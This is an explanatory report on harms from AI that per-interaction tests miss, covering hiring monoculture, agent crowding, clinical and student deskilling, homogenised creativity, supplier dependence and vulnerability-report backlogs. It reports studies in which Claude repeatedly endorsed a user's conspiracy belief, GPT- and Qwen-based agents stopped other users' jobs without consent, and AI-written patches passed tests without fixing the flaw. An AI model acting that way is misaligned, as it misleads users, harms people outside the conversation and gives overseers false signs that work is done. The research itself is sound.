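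Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will rationally adopt, whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither adopted it. A test of the algorithm alone would correctly show that it is more accurate than a human evaluator. The result does not hold for every algorithm, since a perfect one would lead the firms to hire the two best candidates. The size of the loss also depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there.

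Users may also check a tool less carefully as it improves. Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time and its users catch nine errors in ten, so 0.5% of its answers contain uncaught errors. If a new version is wrong only 1% of the time, but users trust it more and catch just two errors in ten, that figure rises to 0.8%. These numbers are invented, and the new version would be an improvement if users caught more than half of its errors. Whether a lower error rate reduces uncaught errors therefore depends on how carefully users check.

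### Thresholds and feedback

Some harms appear only when too many people do the same thing at once. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment with agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. In the last round, nine agents each had one job to finish and chose between two servers without seeing the others' choices. One server could complete six jobs and the other two, so a good split would finish eight of the nine jobs.

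When the researchers gave all nine agents the same accurate evidence that the larger server was working again, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol all chose that server. They finished six jobs and left the smaller server idle. Each choice made sense given what the agent knew.

Ezaki and colleagues then added an unexplained number to each prompt. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others they received different ones. Across 24 groups of each kind, the agents chose the larger server almost equally often, 160 times out of 216 with a common number and 158 times with different numbers. But the groups with different numbers finished 7.25 jobs on average, about 40% more than the 5.12 finished by groups with a common number. The effect also appeared with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but not with two other models in the same comparison.

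In markets, many similar choices can affect the next round of choices. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models AI wealth advisers that use the same market data and risk models. Their combined orders move prices, and the new prices enter their next risk checks, so a wave of selling can cause more selling. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes how shared behaviour among trading agents leaves some risk that diversification can't remove. This also follows from the variance formula, because as n grows, the variance of the *share* of agents that fail approaches p(1 − p)r, which is zero only if r is zero.

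Feedback can also weaken a shared tendency. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings respond to the agents' choices. Agreement among the agents was extreme on the first day, but how long it lasted depended on the market's institutions, not the mix of models.

### Slow accumulation and small shifts

Harm can also build up within one person. Sharma and colleagues described long conversations in which Claude repeatedly endorsed a user's belief in a conspiracy. The fortieth endorsement may do more damage than the first because the user already relies on the previous thirty-nine. Any loss of skill would have to build up too, since delegating a job once doesn't make someone forget how to do it. A judge who marks each answer as harmful or harmless could reasonably mark them all harmless, and the measured harm would then add up to zero.

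The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described a related problem in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985). He argued that the reason one person in a population gets a disease can differ from the reason the disease is more common in one population than in another. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, Rose wrote, studies comparing individuals would lead researchers to think that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would be the main cause, but because everyone smoked equally, it could not explain why one person got cancer and another did not.

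Rose also argued that a small risk to many people can cause more cases than a large risk to a few. Suppose some trait, such as a tendency to believe rumours, follows a bell curve, and the top 5% of people have a serious problem with it. If everyone moves up by a fifth of a standard deviation, a change few would notice in themselves, the share above that threshold rises to about 7.4%, and the number of serious cases grows by almost half. Comparing heavy users of a chatbot with light users might not reveal this shift if the chatbot had also changed what the light users read and whom they talked to. Researchers would need to compare whole populations, or the same population over time, to detect it.

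### Effects on people who are not users

A per-interaction rate leaves out effects on people who take no part in the interaction. The job applicants in the hiring examples do not use the model that ranks them and may not know it exists. An employer could be satisfied with every ranking even if the same applicants were being rejected everywhere. Economists call an effect on someone outside a transaction an externality, or spillover. For example, an antibiotic prescription that is right for one patient can contribute to resistance that harms others. Spillovers can also be beneficial, as when one person uses a model to fix a fault in software that thousands of others run.

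Measuring a spillover requires data on the people it reaches. Adding more conversations to the sample does not help if none of those people are in them.

### Safe parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system and can't be established by examining its components one at a time. Engineers can't determine whether a chemical plant is safe by inspecting a valve, because the plant's safety depends on what the valve is connected to and how people operate it. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, most likely because the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which the software mistook for touchdown and shut off the engines too early. Engineers knew that the legs could produce such signals, and the software met its written requirements, so the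 spacecraft could crash without any component failing. Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of controlling how parts interact, as well as making each part reliable.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to AI in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). A persuasive email may be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud, and the difference may be in a link or attachment that the model is never given. They conclude that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for example in email filters. This seems right for outputs with many innocent uses, but less so for the few that would be dangerous in almost any context, where the rate at which a model produces them is informative. Harmless outputs can also combine into something harmful, which a test that scores each output separately will miss.

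Good behaviour in individual AI agents often does not carry over to teams of them, according to *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. To find out why, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared one agent with a team of nine running on the same Claude model. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

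One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it was impossible to do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. A second task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, and on that task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a model's result on one task was a poor guide to how a team of its copies would do on another.

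Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team tended to keep to their own part of the program, and were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix it. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the recommender. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, but making one agent responsible for safety and giving the team a written safety specification usually did.

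The researchers chose these two tasks because earlier work had found a gap there, so the results don't show how common such gaps are. Because the goals conflicted, a team that missed more patients also spent less money, so it struck a different balance from the single agent rather than simply doing worse work.

In many real settings, the agents would work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied 77 such scenarios, where the models could handle every individual request. In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value. When each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could message each other, they achieved 30%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in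 teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

Agents running on GPT and Qwen models also stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, so judging runs by the group's total output would have favoured behaviour that the affected users would probably resent.

Changing how the agents worked together reduced many of these failures. In a simulated clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments for patients, extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a single Opus 5 agent handling every patient. Paliskara and colleagues caution that nobody may be able to give such instructions when strangers' agents share a workspace.

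### When adding up works

Adding up the harms gives the right answer if each failure affects only the person in the conversation, does the same damage no matter how many other failures there are, and doesn't change how anyone behaves. Wrong advice about the dose of a household medicine comes close to meeting these conditions. Twice as many wrong answers would poison about twice as many people, and a poisoning in one town doesn't make a poisoning in another any worse.

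For harms like these, correlation makes the total less predictable without changing its expected value, and this unpredictability shrinks relative to the total as the number of unrelated types of case grows. If the 1,000 hospitals share one model and face 10,000 types of case, each with a 1% chance of error, the expected number of errors is 100,000 and the standard deviation is about 10,000, or 10%. If the hospitals used independent tools, the standard deviation would be about 0.3% of the expected number. An insurer might care about the difference, but a health ministry estimating the average burden of errors could reasonably ignore it.

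Spare capacity can also make interactions nearly independent. When Ezaki and colleagues reduced the number of waiting jobs from nine to six, or gave the agents another round, crowding onto the larger server no longer made the outcome worse.

Even where harm does not grow in proportion to the number of failures, a small change is often roughly proportional:

change in harm ≈ harm from one more failure at the present scale × change in the number of failures

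A developer replacing one version of a model with a slightly better one can often use the difference in their failure rates to estimate the change in harm, if little else changes. The developer has to estimate the harm from one more failure by observing the deployment, because it may be much larger or smaller than the harm of the same failure in a test. The developer also has to measure it again as use grows, since an estimate from a service with a million users may be badly wrong for one with a billion.

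## What happens to skills and shared knowledge when many people rely on AI?

A tool can give good answers while its users get worse at working without it. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to test people with the tool switched off.

### Doctors working without the tool

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and on average they seem to help. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of procedures with AI and 36.7% without it.

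Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied how doctors performed without AI after they had started using it. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI for some colonoscopies but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 procedures. Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure, which are more dangerous, barely changed.

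No test of the tool's answers could have detected this drop. Such a test measures how many growths the tool marks correctly, so it excludes procedures done with the tool off, which is where the drop occurred.

The study's main weakness is that it compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The patients also differed, but at least one difference, the higher share of men in the second period, should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas.

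A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it, and measured the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%, which was no different from the starting level once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Three of those seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so that group's result is uncertain. For the experienced doctors, the estimate is precise enough to make a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely.

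Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the tool. The AI also did not measurably help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so perhaps they never came to rely on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

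Even if the Polish effect is real, patients as a whole may have benefited. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 8 points when it is on, as in the trials, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off. Overall detection then improves if doctors use AI in more than 6/14, or 43%, of procedures. The Polish centres used it in 53%, which would mean a net gain of about 1.4 points.

But the 8-point benefit may be an overestimate. If the doctors in the trials had already got used to AI, their unaided detection rates might have dropped, making the tool look better by comparison. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility, though Zhou thinks it is hard to support without examining each trial's design. In the extreme case, where 6 of the 8 points came from this drop, the AI's real benefit would be 2 points, and doctors would have to use it in more than 75% of procedures for overall detection to improve.

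### Practice scores and test scores

Randomised trials are easier to run in education, where researchers can compare how students perform with AI and how they perform later without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran such a trial with nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey, who practised mathematics with one of two AI tutors or with no AI. Both tutors ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, but one worked like ordinary ChatGPT and the other gave hints without revealing the answer.

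According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test taken without AI. Pupils with the hint-giving tutor solved 127% more practice problems, but did no better or worse on the test than pupils who had practised without AI. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch.

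Someone checking each answer would have noticed that one tutor gave away solutions, and might have guessed that it was worse for learning. But they could not have known that more than doubling the number of solved problems would leave test scores unchanged. Testing GPT-4 itself would have produced the same score for both tutors. The trial covered one subject at one school with a model that is now old, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere.

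Withholding help is not always better. Fischer, Rau and Rilke had 334 university students prepare for an exam, with rewards for good results. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use the tutor throughout scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read by themselves first, the opposite of what the Turkish results suggest. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a mathematics experiment in which AI help after a mistake made the next attempt more likely to succeed. The evidence that it also raised scores on a delayed test was only marginally significant.

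### A tutor that few students used

The University of Maryland planned to offer an AI assistant to all its 40,000 students, and its provost asked the education researcher Jing Liu to study it first. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and could draw on course materials the instructor had selected.

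In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report results for 2,379 students. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support. Participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

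These are large effects for a tool that hardly anyone used. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those did so only once. If the whole drop in grades came from students who used it, the average loss per user would be

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations

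which would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Usage may have been higher in the sections that produced the 0.37 figure, but a few conversations with a chatbot can hardly do this much damage.

About 85% of the students never received an answer from the assistant, so if the effect is real, most of it must have reached students some other way. Perhaps instructors ran their courses differently once an assistant was available. The two groups of instructors may also have differed to begin with, since randomly assigning only 30 people often produces uneven groups. The assistant also did little tutoring, because only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer rather than provide one. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning. If the harm did come from changes in how instructors taught, no test of the assistant's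 answers would have found it.

*Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a trial that gives a clearer example of an effect on people other than the users. Teachers used AI, and their pupils found lessons less interesting and less enjoyable.

### Trials in which students learned more

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the largest contrary result from a school setting. The randomised trial included 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half of the classes built lessons around Gemini's Guided Learning feature for about eight weeks, with two pupils sharing each device. Pupils in those classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than pupils in the other classes, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile.

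The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was also testing its own product, although an outside organisation wrote and ran the assessments. The AEA RCT Registry, where researchers register trials, lists 1,637 pupils in the final assessment and 1,423 in the balanced panel, so results are missing for a fair number of those who enrolled. The trial measured learning right after the lessons ended, not how much pupils remembered later.

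Google also analysed the conversations and found that Gemini gave a direct solution in 2.1% of its messages and asked a guiding question in 76.4%. Someone who saw only these rates would have expected pupils to learn something, as they did, but could not have predicted which pupils would benefit. The estimated gain rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation of prior skill in mathematics, from about 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below average to about 0.45 for a pupil one above. A tool with the same rates could therefore leave weaker pupils further behind their classmates than they were before.

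*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar average result with 7,200 students. Two of its researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, had also worked on the Turkish study. Instructors designed their own AI tools with technical help, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term. On exams without AI, scores rose by 0.26 or 0.32 standard deviations, depending on whether the analysis was by class or by student. Course ratings did not detectably change, so students' satisfaction would not have revealed the improvement.

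The instructors devised 33 types of use, from simulated clients to exam practice, and the trial was too small to show which worked. Some of the gain may also have come from the instructors' effort in redesigning their courses. Li and colleagues think their result differs from the negative ones because the instructors controlled the tools. This is plausible and fits the Sierra Leone trial, where teachers also planned the lessons. But the trials differ in many other ways, including the students' ages and the models, so comparing them cannot show whether instructor control explains the difference.

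Other trials compare AI with human tutors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 165 British pupils got help from either a human tutor or an AI, with a human tutor checking every message the AI wrote. Those with the AI solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, against 60.7% for those with a human tutor. *StudentBench* (2026) reports equivalent gains from AI and human tutors for students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. So using AI doesn't always make people less able to work without it, and a developer can't reliably predict whether it will from the Turkish trial or from practice scores.

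### Better work that is more alike

Loss of skill can be measured in a single person, but loss of variety can be seen only across a group, and it can happen even as each member's work improves. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found this pattern in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They had 293 people write eight-sentence stories, either alone or with the option of seeing one or up to five ideas from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories. Those by writers who could see five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than those by people working alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, a measure that included whether a publisher could develop the story. The weaker writers gained most. But the stories by writers with access to AI were more similar to one another than those by people working alone.

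Anyone rating the stories one by one would have concluded that AI made them more original. Testers have to compare answers with each other to detect the loss of variety, which they can easily do before release by giving a model the same request many times. The experiment's main weakness is that the writers could only ask for ready-made ideas, and could not discuss a draft with the model or ask for something stranger.

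Later work mostly agrees. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that people working with AI did somewhat better on creative tasks (by 0.27 standard deviations) but had much less diverse ideas (by 0.86). In an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025), however, more than 800 people in over 40 countries saw example ideas from earlier participants, some mixed with ideas from ChatGPT. When many of the examples came from AI, the group's ideas became more varied, but individual ideas were no more creative. Whether AI narrows a group's ideas may depend on whether it replaces other sources of ideas or adds to them.

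A similar pattern appears in science. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu, Li and Evans used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics and involved 22% less engagement between scientists.

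These data are observational, and scientists who adopt AI may already have been more productive or better funded, so the tools probably don't triple anyone's output. Much of the research also predates chatbots and used older kinds of machine learning, which work best where there is already a lot of data. That may explain the narrowing, because scientists would move towards topics with large datasets. If so, the narrowing would happen even with a tool that never made a mistake, and a chatbot that needs no dataset might not cause it.

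### Questions that nobody asks in public

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and the answers stay online for anyone with the same problem. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, only they get the answer. If a public answer would have helped 500 later readers, replacing it with an equally good private one loses most of its value, unless the chatbot can help those readers too.

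Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparison sites. These were similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was less accessible, and forums on mathematics, a subject ChatGPT then handled poorly. Experienced users also posted less, and the number of good posts fell too, so chatbots were not merely replacing duplicate questions. By the end of 2025 the site received only a few thousand questions a month, down from around 200,000 at its peak.

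ChatGPT can't explain the whole decline, because Stack Overflow had already been losing activity for years. The comparison with other sites is meant to account for that trend, but it works only if activity on all the sites would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a decline on Stack Overflow but no clear one in programming communities on Reddit, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers. Public discussion therefore doesn't necessarily disappear when a chatbot can answer people's questions.

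The decline could eventually affect the models, since AI developers trained them partly on these public answers. A new programming tool will have fewer public questions and answers about it than an old one did at the same age. Developers can instead use official documentation, code that a model can run to check its own answers, and conversations with their own users. But those conversations are private, so they help the companies that already have the most users and are of little use to a new competitor or a university. Researchers can test how well today's models answer questions about recent tools, but such a test can't show whether the models would have answered better if people had kept posting.

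### Reliance on a few suppliers

If people lose skills or public sources of help, it matters more whether the AI is available when they need it. Per-interaction failure rates leave out outages, because a model that is down gives no answers to count. A service that is unavailable 0.1% of the time is down for about nine hours a year, and all its customers lose it during the same hours. Switching to a rival may not help, because the same fault can disrupt both services. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours.

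Dependence can also be hard to see. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee covers American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It describes this use as widespread but hard to track, since a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. Anysphere built its coding model Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that this became public only when an outside developer identified it. Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, so their use of Chinese models would not appear in spending figures.

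The committees compare this with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models could also take years and cost taxpayers billions. Their own evidence is less alarming. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that one of them, part of a larger system, would take six months to replace, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Three companies are also too few to show how dependent the economy is, and the two committee chairmen were arguing for a national effort to build American alternatives.

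Open weights protect against some kinds of dependence. Unlike a model reached over the internet, a model that a company has downloaded can be kept running if the developer goes out of business or changes its terms. The company can still lose access to later versions, and the committees note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

The committees also warn that Chinese models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Better tests of the models' answers could find at least some of those differences. But these tests could not have produced DoorDash's six-month estimate, which depends on how its engineers built the surrounding system, or shown how many other companies would need to replace the same model at the same time.

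## How do institutions change when each AI output is acceptable?

Some of AI's effects on institutions grow as the models improve. A university, a court or a software project has to deal with whatever people send it, which takes time even when the work is correct. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct.

### Correct proofs and young mathematicians

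In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and Claude completed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The proof also settles the original Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the work took about six weeks and produced some 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. Members of the Lean community compiled the code themselves and confirmed that it passes. The proof would therefore get a perfect score on a test that counts false proofs, although mathematicians had not yet had time to understand it.

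Shortly before, three graduate students at MIT had asked people at the start of their careers how AI was affecting them. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) collected answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* report these results:

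| Subject of the question | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a job that can lead to tenure | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The survey was voluntary, and the students who ran it warn that the sample isn't representative. People worried about AI probably had more reason to respond. If those whose prospects had worsened were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 44%, not 70%. The question about staying in academic mathematics, as Romero quotes it, doesn't mention AI, so some people may have been thinking of research funding. But Radar Digital reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, though only 8% had decided to. Nobody will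 know for some years how many leave.

Some respondents had already stopped talking to colleagues about unfinished work because they feared that somebody would use a model to solve the problem first. One described a visitor who heard about a problem the respondent's group was still working on and then presented an AI-generated proof. The proof may have been good, but if many mathematicians keep quiet about their work, they will find fewer collaborators and duplicate each other's efforts more often, and nobody could detect this by checking proofs.

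Competition may also explain why people pay for a tool they dislike. DeepTech reports that about 17% of the respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, more from fear of falling behind than from enthusiasm. Such competitive pressure is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because it changes people's incentives without any accident or misuse.

### Software flaws that nobody has time to fix

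In software security, the same kind of pressure falls on maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, often as volunteers. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to its strongest models for finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. It also uses Claude models to search open-source software itself and reports what they find to the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard, which on 2 November showed:

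| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the flaws they checked, which is a good result for the model's individual answers. But maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

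VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security firm, counts only 217 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 4,866 other flaws had reached maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why VulnCheck's count of fixes is lower than the dashboard's. VulnCheck counted the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the dashboard includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The dashboard's larger count is therefore probably the better estimate of repairs.

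VulnCheck also points out that Anthropic added 11,813 findings between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked fixed rose by 15. This comparison is a little unfair, because most of Anthropic's findings have not yet reached a maintainer who could fix them. (KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.) But the findings waiting for human review are also a backlog. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October, and that human capacity was the bottleneck.

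The size of a backlog depends on the difference between two speeds:

growth of backlog = reports received − reports dealt with

A maintainer who can deal with 10 reports a month will keep up if 8 arrive each month, but if 12 arrive, the backlog grows by 24 a year. Making the reports more accurate doesn't shorten the queue and may lengthen it, because a maintainer can close a false report but has to write and test a fix for a real flaw.

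Not all maintainers find the reports accurate. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault writes that of the first 34 Stenberg assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Anthropic's 94.2% covers only the flaws that outside firms checked, but Anthropic also sends maintainers some reports without that check, including when they ask for everything in bulk. According to KIberblick, curl has accepted reports of low- or medium-severity flaws only in public since 26 October, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports. This saves its maintainers some private correspondence, but anyone can now read about those flaws before they are fixed.

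Checking each finding before reporting it seems to help. KIberblick's small AI-assisted search has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 96 of them (80%). That share is much higher than Anthropic's, though Anthropic's findings have led to more fixes overall (629).

Models could also help to write the fixes. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious, complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. Six hard cases are weak evidence about ordinary flaws, and newer models may do better. But if maintainers have to examine each AI-written patch carefully, they will have a backlog of patches to review instead of fixes to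 write.

The 629 patches improve security even if a backlog remains, because the unpatched flaws existed before any model found them. The backlog becomes dangerous if attackers can use similar models to find the same flaws before maintainers fix them. VulnCheck's data show little sign of this so far, as attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic.

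### More hypotheses than experiments

Scientists describe a similar backlog. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that for about 44% the main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output.

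If a fraction s of a project can't be made faster, and AI makes everything else k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose experiments take 60% of a research project's time, and analysis and writing take the rest. If AI makes analysis and writing ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.56 times as fast. Even if they took no time at all, it would be only 1.67 times as fast. A more accurate model would generate better hypotheses, but researchers would still have to grow cells to test them.

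The surveyed scientists came from online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented, and most of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI. A longer list of hypotheses can also help, since a laboratory can pick a better idea from a hundred than from three. The backlog does harm only if scientists choose badly from it. Codreanu and colleagues report a tilt towards safer questions, which would be harmful if the neglected questions are more important, but a survey of how scientists feel about their backlog can't show whether they are.

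### When good writing stops being informative

Institutions have long relied on good work taking effort. Effort limits how much people submit, which is why journals and software projects could read nearly everything they received. Readers can also infer something about a person from the effort their submission required. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how this works for job seekers. Employers can use a qualification to identify able applicants, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get than others do.

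A cover letter works in a similar way. Suppose half the applicants for a job are suitable, and 80% of the suitable ones write a letter carefully tailored to it, compared with 20% of the others. An employer who reads a tailored letter can be 80% confident that its writer is suitable. If everyone can then use a chatbot, those shares might rise to 95% and 90%. The letters would be better on average, but the writer of a tailored letter would have only a 51% chance of being suitable, barely above the 50% chance for any applicant.

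In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found signs of this on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Employers there used to be willing to pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications, but this stopped after language models arrived. Galdin and Silbert estimated that if written applications became useless as a signal, the most able fifth of workers would get hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These estimates come from an economic model in which employers can't invent a new way of judging applicants, so they are better read as the size of the loss before anyone adapts.

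Employers do adapt. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same website when it gave some workers a tool that wrote cover letters. Workers with the tool got more replies. But the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by 51%, and employers began to give more weight to work history. That change hurts capable beginners, who have no work history, even if they never used the tool.

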